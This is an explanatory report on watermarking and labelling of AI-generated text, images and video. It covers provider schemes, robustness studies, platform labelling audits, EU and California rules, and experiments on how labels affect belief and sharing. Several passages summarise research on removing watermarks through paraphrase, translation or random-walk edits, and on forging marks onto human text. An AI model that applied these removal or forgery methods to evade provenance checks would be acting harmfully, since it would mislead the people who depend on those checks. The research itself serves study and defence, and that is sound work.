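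Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 5 October that over the following weeks it would start marking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU. Business customers anywhere can have text from certain models marked, but they must turn the mark on themselves. Someone who writes propaganda with ChatGPT outside the EU therefore produces unmarked text by default.

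Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the public check text for its watermark. Anthropic gives access to its detector to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU, and to some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations one by one. It cites the risk of missed marks and false positives, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Both companies say a positive result doesn't identify the user.

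Other developers have published their own methods. In *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026), the French company Mistral reported that its detector found 91–95% of marked 256-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's. Meta published a method called TextSeal in May. It is hard to say which method is best, because each company's comparison favours its own. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text. Meta found that TextSeal beat SynthID-Text, and Mistral found that its method beat all three.

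Each company also has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT. Someone who wants to know whether any major model wrote a passage would have to ask every provider. Using more detectors would also produce more false alarms. Five independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would together flag 4.9% of human texts. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), an independent study for the European Commission, proposes a public service that would pass a text to each participating provider's detector. This would make checking easier, but false alarms would still accumulate across the detectors.

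### What editing, paraphrase and translation do to the mark

In Google's experiments, the scores for each token depended on the four tokens before it. Replacing one token therefore spoils the evidence from that token and the next four. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random, only 59% of positions (0.9⁵) still have their original token and the original four before it. If the editor replaces 25%, only 24% do.

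OpenAI measured a similar fall for textGrain, according to a Chinese newspaper interview with textGrain's first author (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*). In 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. A careful human editor could easily change a quarter of the words in a draft without meaning to hide where it came from.

The broadest independent comparison is in *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces WaterPark, a platform for testing many watermarks against many kinds of editing. The table shows part of the main experiment, in which an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters wrote conclusions for academic papers. The "light" and "heavier" paraphrases come from two settings of the same automatic paraphraser. For the last column, another program translated the text into French and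 back. The figures are true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Unedited | Light paraphrase | Heavier paraphrase | Into French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists that change with the context | 99.3% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 65.4% | 49.8% | 23.2% |
| One fixed green list | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |

SynthID-Text detection is almost perfect on untouched text but misses more than three-quarters of texts that have been translated into French and back. The fixed list of green words does far better because a green word stays green wherever the paraphraser moves it. But an outsider can also work out a fixed list more easily from a large sample of the model's writing, and anyone who knows the list can imitate the mark.

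Even the stronger methods failed against a better paraphraser. Liang and colleagues took texts in which the detectors had found a mark and had ChatGPT rewrite each one once, after which detection fell below 30% for every method. They note that such a capable rewriter may fall outside the attacks they set out to study. That limit was reasonable when they designed the test, but it is less so now that strong open-weight models are free to download. These models may leave no mark of their own on the text they rewrite, whereas Claude would leave one.

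Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report much worse results. Their detectors missed 70–83% of marked texts before any editing. But they tested only 30 texts per method, and for green lists they required a *z* of 4, while WaterPark's 1% false positive rate corresponds to a *z* of about 2.3. A 200-token passage with 125 green tokens has a *z* of 3.5, so it would be detected at WaterPark's threshold but missed at theirs. WaterPark is the better guide to how much paraphrasing matters, though it didn't test Gemini or Claude themselves, and neither of Anthropic's explanations gives a detection rate.

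People also mix AI text with their own. In WaterPark, the detector for SynthID-Text caught 3.9% of cases when the marked passage made up only a tenth of the document, because the unmarked words diluted the signal. This problem seems easier to fix than paraphrase. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) searches a document for stretches with an unusually strong signal instead of calculating one score for the whole. It reports confident detection even when marked text made up a tenth of the total.

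The design of the watermark affects how much editing it can survive. In a method that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the key completely determines each draw. This gives a strong signal, but the same prompt always produces the same answer. TextGrain leaves part of the draw random and sets a limit, which OpenAI calls an entropy budget, on how much of that randomness the key may use up. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out what this costs. Suppose that in a text of *n* tokens a share of about *n*^−*p* still carries the mark after editing, and that the model's uncertainty about each token is about *n*^−*q*. For very long texts, they prove that a detector can find the mark only if

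- *p* + *q* < 1/2 for textGrain (in its basic form)
- *p* + *q*/2 < 1/2 for Aaronson's method

When the model has plenty of choice, *q* is zero and the two conditions are the same. As the text becomes more predictable, textGrain can survive less editing by comparison. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a simple scheme that keeps as much randomness as textGrain but can be detected in some cases where textGrain cannot. So the loss comes from textGrain's particular design, and a better design might avoid it.

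### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) that there is a limit to how far engineers can fix these weaknesses. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text worse, and they argue that no strong watermark can exist.

An attacker can remove a watermark without knowing the key or even which kind of watermark the text carries. The attacker runs a program that makes a small random change to the marked answer, keeps the change if the answer is still as good, and repeats this many times. The text moves at random among the good answers to the prompt until its wording barely depends on the original answer, and therefore barely depends on the key. A detector with a low false positive rate flags almost no text written without the key, so it will almost always miss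 this text too.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The attacker must be able to tell whether an answer is still good. Zhang and colleagues find this plausible because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, and because models keep getting better at it. The small changes must also be able to carry the text far from its starting point within a reasonable number of steps, which mathematicians call rapid mixing. (There must be many good answers, too, but if there is only one, the text can't carry a watermark in the first place.)

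Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found that neither held well. Mixing was slow, and every text still had traces of its origin after hundreds of edits. The best automatic judges of quality were right about an edit only 77% of the time, and their mistakes accumulate. If the mistakes were independent, a judge would get ten edits in a row right only about 7% of the time. The automated attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but this fell to 10% when people checked whether the resulting text was still good.

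These results are evidence against the claim that removal is inevitable in practice. They don't refute the proof, which describes what would follow if its assumptions were true, and better automatic judges would bring the first assumption closer to being true. Providers also have more reason to worry about the rewrites in WaterPark, which replaced the whole text at once and defeated the detector in more than 70% of cases, than about this attack, which makes many small changes. The two experiments used different texts and watermarks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but someone who wants to remove a mark will choose whichever method works better. Spammers may not care much if the text gets a little worse, and the definition of a strong watermark doesn't require it to survive attacks that lower the text's quality.

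Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its mark, and adds that one could then question whether the text is still AI-generated. This is a fair reply if a person rewrote the text, but text rewritten by another model is as much AI-generated as before.

### When the mark leads to the wrong author

A missed watermark lets AI text pass as human. Wrongly flagging human text as AI-generated can do more harm to an individual, such as a student whose university then accuses them of cheating.

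Chance is one cause of false positives, but designers can control this error fairly well. Sander and colleagues give a formula for the probability that unmarked text will reach a given score under Aaronson's method. A university could therefore require a much higher score before it acts, but it would then miss more marked essays, especially short ones.

A stricter threshold doesn't help when the mark is present but the ideas are the student's own. The watermark attaches to words that the model chooses, whoever supplied the content. For example, a green-list watermark might make 65% of a chatbot's tokens green. If the chatbot corrects the grammar in a student's 1,000-token essay and replaces 100 tokens, the expected total is 515 green tokens, which gives a *z* of 0.9, too low for detection. If it rewrites half the essay for style, the expected total is 575 and *z* is 4.7, which is stronger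 evidence than in the 200-token example.

Light proofreading usually leaves no detectable mark, but a thorough polish can. A translation by Claude is marked throughout because Claude picks every word, even if a person wrote the original without help. People who write in a second language are likely to be at particular risk of having their own work flagged. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raises the same problem for press officers, whose releases could carry a mark because they used Claude to tidy or translate them. Anthropic warns that its detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, but a teacher or employer who sees a positive result may not have read that warning.

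Someone can also misuse a real watermark by editing the marked text. In the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens, changing "safe" to "unsafe" would alter the colours of at most two tokens if each word is one token. *z* would fall only from 4.2 to about 4.0, so the detector would still attribute the passage to the model, even though it now says the opposite of what the model wrote. Puccetti sees a basic trade-off here, because a watermark that survives ordinary editing also survives malicious editing, while a digital signature that breaks at the first change is easy to remove. Using both doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can delete the signature, change the text and leave the watermark in place.

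Forgers may be able to add a watermark to text that never had one. The United Nations University article describes 2024 work in which researchers at ETH Zurich learned enough from a watermarked model's answers to put its mark on human writing. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for less than $50, against schemes that experts had considered secure.

Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on text watermarked with TextSeal picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. They present this as a benefit, since a company can use the trace to tell that somebody has copied its model. But text written by one company's model may then carry a trace of another company's watermark.

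## Do the marks become labels that viewers see?

Few people who see a marked picture check it for a mark. The mark can help the rest only if a platform reads it for them and shows a label. The generator has to mark the file, the mark has to survive the upload, and the platform has to look for the mark and then put a label where viewers will notice it. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, 41% of AI-made files would end up with a label.

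### One video on eight platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test that followed one video from its creation to what viewers saw. In October 2025 reporters made the video with Sora, confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice. It was in the video's description, which viewers have to open, and it read "Altered or synthetic content", with no mention of AI.

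All eight platforms also removed the Content Credentials, so nobody who saved the video from one of them could check the record later. A platform can remove the record and still show a label, because it can read the record first. Andy Parsons, who works on the C2PA standard at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

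One video is too few to estimate a failure rate. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. The Post also found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible logo nor Content Credentials.

### Indicator's two audits

Indicator ran a much larger test over three weeks in autumn 2025, publishing 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, which a lack of cooperation between companies can't easily explain. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

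Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, then described which generators each platform recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's content |
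| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's images |

All three AI companies used the same vocabulary to record that a file was AI-made, but they stored the record in different places. OpenAI and Google put it inside Content Credentials, using different versions of the standard, while Meta put it in an ordinary metadata field. LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not the ordinary field, and Instagram did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret Google's more complex version.

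LinkedIn scored 67% largely because its system worked for two generators and failed for the third. This kind of failure should be fairly easy to fix, and IPTC recommends that every generator write the information in both places. Until they do, whether a viewer sees a label depends on which company's tool somebody used and where they posted the result. Indicator found that even the device used for the upload made a difference.

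Instagram's result is harder to explain by incompatible formats alone. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta AI, Instagram missed more than half of the images made with its parent company's tool.

Both audits were easy tests in one respect, because they used files from large companies that mark at least some of their output. Platforms probably label a smaller share of deceptive AI content, since people who want to deceive can avoid those companies' tools. Honest users can also declare their use of AI, which would raise the share of their content that is labeled.

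### Wrong labels and unlabelled copies

A platform that labels everything with a mark can mislead viewers about pictures that AI barely changed. In 2024 Meta labeled pictures "Made with AI" if their metadata mentioned an AI tool. Photographers objected because some tools in Adobe Photoshop triggered the label even when AI had left 99% or more of the picture untouched, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is less likely to be false, but viewers learn less from it because it covers both retouched photographs and fully generated images.

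Copies of content that carries a label can also appear without one. In June 2025 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered an audio clip in which two Iraqi Kurdish politicians appeared to discuss rigging an election. The clip was probably fake, but Meta had left it without a label. Euronews (2025) reported that the board called Meta's failure to label every copy of the same manipulated media "incoherent and unjustifiable". Finding identical copies of a known fake is much easier than finding a new fake, so the limits of watermarking explain little of this failure.

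Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports more than 330 million labelled items on Instagram over 29 days in October 2024, with over a trillion views of the label. Users clicked on it or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly once in 17,000 views. Meta counted a view whenever the label appeared on a screen, whether or not the user noticed it. The figures leave out AI content that Meta failed to label, so they don't show what share of AI content it labelled.

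### What platforms have changed since

In 2026, YouTube began labelling some photorealistic AI content that uploaders had not disclosed, according to *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026). In October it added labels for AI-generated music, according to *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Meta made a larger change on 2 December 2026, when it began requiring users to label realistic AI images. It already required labels on realistic AI video and sound, but had stated on a help page that images didn't need them. If Meta detects a realistic AI image without a label, it limits how many people see the post until the creator adds one or successfully asks for a review. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Meta will also stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Obviously unreal content and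 minor edits are exempt.

The penalty gives creators who depend on a large audience a good reason to disclose AI use. It does much less to deter someone whose files carry no mark that Instagram can read, because Meta can only punish what it detects. False alarms also do more harm now, since a wrongly labelled creator loses viewers too. Instagram warns that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Indicator's March audit came before these changes, so today's labelling rates may be higher.

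### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark images, video, sound and text in a form that software can read, so that others can detect them as AI-made. Deployers, the people and organisations that use these systems, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

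Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission's final guidelines exempt translation, grammar correction and spellchecking from the marking duty. Summaries and substantial rewrites still need a mark. Claude's watermark on a translation therefore goes further than the guidelines require.

Accounts of these rules give different dates, partly because several documents appeared within weeks of each other and partly because the EU changed the timetable.

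| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission publishes the code of practice on marking and labelling |
| July 2026 | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, confirm that the code is adequate |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission approves the content of its guidelines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 takes effect, as does California's AI Transparency Act |
| 2 December 2026 | The extra time for AI systems already on the EU market before August runs out |
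| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code must make their watermark detection work together |

The European Commission published the code on 10 June (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*; European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) left formal adoption of the separate guidelines until translations were ready. Some older articles, including one on Mondaq, mention a proposed pause in the marking duty until 2 February 2027, but lawmakers later settled on 2 December 2026.

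The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is voluntary, but companies that follow it have a simpler way to show that they comply with the law. It requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, video, sound and text in document files, because no single technique yet meets all the law's requirements. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Signatories must also offer detectors, though they may restrict the one for free-form text to verified experts.

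The February 2027 deadline is meant to spare people from checking with every provider in turn. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out the options. Companies can build a common interface that sends each query to the right detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the file that identifies the detector to use, run a shared detector, or propose another solution that works as well.

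By September 2026, 95 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the part of the code on marking (European Commission, 2026). Midjourney, xAI, ElevenLabs, Adobe and TikTok were not on the Commission's list. They still have to obey the law, and must persuade regulators that their own measures are adequate.

How well the marks must perform is less clear. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no widely accepted benchmarks exist, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. A regulator could then struggle to tell a robust watermark from one whose developer chose easy edits to test it on.

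The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 did not count platforms that merely host other people's content as deployers, according to Covington (2026). The Commission encouraged these platforms to preserve marks and tell viewers about AI content, but Article 50 did not oblige them to. Very large platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks, and prominent labels on deepfakes are one way to do so. The code is stricter with deployers, whose labels viewers must be able to recognise immediately, without clicking. The YouTube notice that the Post found would fail that standard, but the standard applies to the person who used the AI, not to the platform.

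California comes closer to filling this gap. Its AI Transparency Act requires AI providers with at least a million monthly users to offer a public detector. Another law, signed in October 2025, will require large platforms to make information about a file's AI origin "conspicuously available" from 1 January 2027.

### Whether the required detectors exist

Ten days after the European and Californian rules took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS published a test of the detectors. They examined 13 companies with enough users to fall under California's law:

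- Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral and Grok, xAI's chatbot
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate sound
- TikTok

Seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own AI tool, in a study that ran 243 tests in total. Indicator said the missing detectors seemed to break the law. The case was stronger under California's rules, because the EU's December deadline for older systems had not yet passed.

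The detectors that existed also had gaps. A survey by EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that OpenAI's detector could check still images and sound but not video. Google's missed a photograph of a screen showing an image made with Google's AI. EBU also cites a Reuters analysis from July in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Cropping is among the most common edits to a picture, so a mark that it can remove will often be missing when a journalist checks.

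Access has improved since the August test because Google's detector website is now open to the public. The detectors' current accuracy is harder to judge because the August results describe only the versions then in use, and a company can change its detector at any time.

No regulator appears to have fined a company under Article 50 or California's law by early December 2026. The lack of fines is weak evidence about compliance because the rules took effect so recently. The EU's grace period for older AI systems ended only on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

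China has required labels on AI content since September 2025. On 28 April 2026 its internet regulator warned three of ByteDance's AI services about missing labels and ordered them to fix this, according to *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company Billo. The warning is evidence that the regulator checks for labels, but it doesn't show that Chinese viewers now see them on most AI content.

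### Detection without a mark

When a file carries no mark, or has lost it, a detector has to infer AI origin from the content itself. Developers usually train such detectors on large collections of AI-made and human-made examples, so that they learn the statistical traces generators leave. These detectors can work on unmarked output, including output from open-weight models. But there is no secret signal to check for, and the traces can change with each new generator.

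In early 2026, reporters for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools quickly identified a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing as AI-generated, though ChatGPT itself did not. They struggled more with an invented scene of a seaside port, perhaps because companies train some detectors mainly on faces. Few could analyse video, and those gave mixed results. Seven could check sound, and the best of these, from Sensity and Resemble.ai, identified AI voices and music even after heavy alteration.

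The detectors were better at recognising real images than fake ones. Most missed AI edits to real photographs, including an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House posted. Changing one detail leaves most of the real photograph in place, so the detector has much less to find. The Times concluded that the tools can support a suspicion but should not settle a case without other evidence.

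In summer 2026, Nvidia released a detector that looks for traces of AI generation in video and doesn't need a watermark. It scores each frame and the whole video, and Nvidia intends it for newsrooms and content moderators. The EBU had mixed results with the demo version.

For text, detectors of this kind do surprisingly well. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. The models then wrote on the same topics from a short, plain request, which gave 297 imitations and 297 plain AI passages in total.

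| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

The detectors caught nearly all the AI text produced by a simple request. They missed more when the model was asked for an imitation, especially in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's passages. Epoch counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss because no passage combined human and AI writing. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%, and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

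On plain, unedited AI text, these detectors do about as well as the best watermark detectors. One tool covers models from three companies, and the public can use it, unlike the detectors for Claude's and ChatGPT's watermarks. But Epoch did not test paraphrasing or editing by hand, so its results don't show whether these detectors would still work after the changes that ruin a text watermark.

The false positive rates also need some caution. Even if a detector flags none of 495 independent human passages, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 60. Each of Epoch's authors supplied five passages, so the passages were not fully independent and the true rate is even less certain. Of Originality.ai's 19 errors, 16 were among the 165 fiction passages. A detector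 can therefore be much less accurate for one kind of writing than for another, and results from Epoch's well-known authors may be a poor guide to how these tools would treat students or people writing in a second language.

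## Do labels reduce deception?

Viewers may see a label without changing what they think or do. A viewer may learn that AI made a picture and still believe that the event happened. Another may doubt the event but think worse of the person shown, or share the post anyway. Researchers therefore measure four outcomes: whether people know that AI made the content, whether they believe its claim, whether the content changes their opinion or judgement, and whether they would share it.

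### Knowledge and belief

Knowledge is the easiest of the four to change. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. When a note said an expert AI model had written the message, 94.6% believed the note. Without a note, only 31% thought AI was the author.

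Labels are less convincing on video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, told viewers that a video was a deepfake, and between 60% and 82% agreed, depending on the experiment. Most of those who agreed cited flaws they had noticed in the video, and fewer than half mentioned the warning.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels reduce belief in misleading AI images, using ones that had really circulated. Each of 7,579 Americans saw one post, with or without a label, and later rated how far they believed its claim. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. The label "Manipulated" lowered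 belief by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that named AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34. Some respondents said they had at first missed the label, a small banner under the picture, and it would be even easier to miss in a busy feed.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a larger effect in Germany in April 2025. They asked 877 Instagram users whether the events in 12 posts had really happened, and the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. Half of the posts used real photographs, a mix closer to what people see on Instagram.

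*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct measure than standard deviations of how often a label prevents a mistake. In the survey, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged 24 posts each. When a false claim came with an AI image, people rejected it 82.1% of the time without a label and 84.9% of the time with one. Labels therefore cut the share of wrong answers from 17.9% to 15.1%, or by about a sixth. The benefit is small partly because most participants already doubted these posts, and it could be larger for a fake that fools most people.

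### Persuasion

In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the messages moved readers' support for a policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made almost no difference. The 95% confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about two points, a fifth of the messages' effect.

This may be because an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, while a photograph is evidence of an event only if somebody took it there. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages and described the AI as an expert, which may have made readers less likely to distrust it. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British study, had a similar result even though readers did respond to the label. They rated labelled text as less accurate and were less interested in the policy it described, but their support for the policy did not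 change.

Larger collections of evidence mostly agree. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators were equally able to change attitudes. One exception is work by Ji and Zhang, described in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive.

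Fake videos can also influence people who know they are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky made one video in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe and another in which a fictional vegan influencer admits to eating meat. Each video had two versions with the same script, a real recording of an actor and a deepfake. The table shows the share of viewers who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

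| Video | No warning | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | 78.9% |

In a control version, noise hid the official's confession, and only 10.4% of viewers based a guilty verdict on the video. Compared with this control, the deepfake raised that share by 76 percentage points without a warning and by 37 with one, so the warning removed about half of the effect. Roughly half of the viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it.

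These groups were small, with 34 to 60 people each, and the story was fictional. Some participants may have treated the fake confession as a clue in a puzzle, which they would not do with a real politician. But the main result has held up in larger samples. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 people each, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Warned viewers still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had seen no video did. In one version, a voice-over also said the witness had fraud convictions, but the video kept about half its effect.

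Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers fall back on the accusation because a warning tells them to disregard it without explaining who was driving the car, which leaves them with no other answer. If this is right, a label that links to an account of what really happened should work better than one that only mentions AI. But a correction may not be enough either. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which fact-checks failed to undo all of the harm to a politician's reputation.

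### Sharing

The label "AI-Generated" had little effect on whether people said they would share a post. Wittenberg and colleagues measured falls in willingness to share of 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations in their two experiments, and neither was statistically significant. The labels "Manipulated" and "False" did reduce willingness to share in the first experiment. People share posts they find funny or relevant as well as posts they believe, so a label can lower belief without stopping a post from spreading.

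In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Willingness to share labelled headlines fell by 0.12 and 0.10 points on a six-point scale in their two experiments, and again neither fall was significant on its own. All four estimates point in the same direction, so there may be a small effect that these studies could not detect. In the first experiment, the AI label reduced belief and sharing by less than a third as much as a "False" label did.

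These are answers to survey questions, and people may behave differently on a real platform. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two recent studies in which engagement with AI-labelled content declined, and notes that this could discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI. But engagement includes likes and comments on harmless pictures, so a decline doesn't show that fewer people share fakes.

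### Do unlabelled fakes gain credibility?

If a platform labels some AI images, viewers may assume that the rest are real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by labelling only three of the six AI images shown to each person in the labelled groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.091 and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019.

With these two numbers, labels lower average belief in AI images only if more than about 17% of those images are labelled. Indicator's audits found 33% coverage across five platforms in autumn 2025, which would give a small net benefit, and 14% on Instagram in March 2026, which would give a tiny net loss. These estimates are rough, because people who see fewer labels may infer less from a missing one. The increase in belief in unlabelled images also seemed to come mainly from real photographs, where more trust is an improvement.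 For unlabelled AI images alone, the increase was 0.011 and not statistically significant.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when labels were present, people more often believed false claims illustrated with real photographs, such as an old picture with a misleading caption. The labels don't cover captions, but participants seem to have taken a missing label as a sign that the whole post was true.

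Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, but their results are compatible with an effect as large as the German one. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the confidence interval in their second experiment reaches 0.022. The evidence favours a real but small effect, at least for images.

A possible remedy is to label authentic content as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe earlier fact-checking research in which adding "Verified" labels to true headlines removed the extra trust in unlabelled ones. Content Credentials from cameras could support a similar label for photographs, though none of these experiments tested one.

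### Do true posts and real footage lose it?

The evidence that labels make people doubt true content is stronger. Altay and Gilardi found that the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, and also lowered ratings of headlines that people had written. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants were also less likely to believe a true claim if its AI illustration carried a label. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a measure where zero means guessing, the average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

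The Debrief reported an experiment with over 400 participants in which labelling science posts as AI-generated raised the credibility of misinformation and lowered that of correct information. The drop for correct information fits the other studies, but the rise for misinformation conflicts with most of them, so that result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

The damage a label does depends partly on what people think it means. When Altay and Gilardi didn't explain the label, readers reacted as if AI had written the whole article. When they explained that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft, the label had no significant effect. With a vague label such as Meta's "AI info", viewers have to guess how much AI did.

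False labels can also lead people to dismiss real footage. Wrongly calling the official's real confession a deepfake cut the share of people who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8% (see the table above). The fall was much smaller for the influencer, whose guilt ratings showed no statistically significant fall. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also made viewers of the official's real confession less sure of his guilt, but did not make them more likely to call the video fake.

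An older experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, shows that this suspicion can extend to real videos. Participants watched four real videos and one deepfake, after a warning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video.

People who want to deny real evidence can exploit doubts about whether content is authentic, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. They don't need a label to do so. In January 2021, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a real video of him conceding the election was a deepfake.

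### Which harms a label can address

Labels correct only the mistake of taking generated content for a record of something that happened, so they are best suited to countering false beliefs about public events. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe how a generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused the stock market to dip. A prominent label might have prevented some of the dip if it had appeared before traders acted.

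Labels offer less protection against false accusations, because many viewers think worse of the person targeted even after being warned that the content is fake. Labels also do little to make political arguments less persuasive. A campaign could label thousands of messages as AI-written, and they would remain almost as persuasive.

Some harms don't depend on deception. A sexual image of a real person humiliates that person even if every viewer knows AI made it. Spam wastes people's time and crowds out other content, and labeling it doesn't reduce the amount in the feed. A platform could use the underlying watermark to filter or demote spam, but that is a different measure from labeling.

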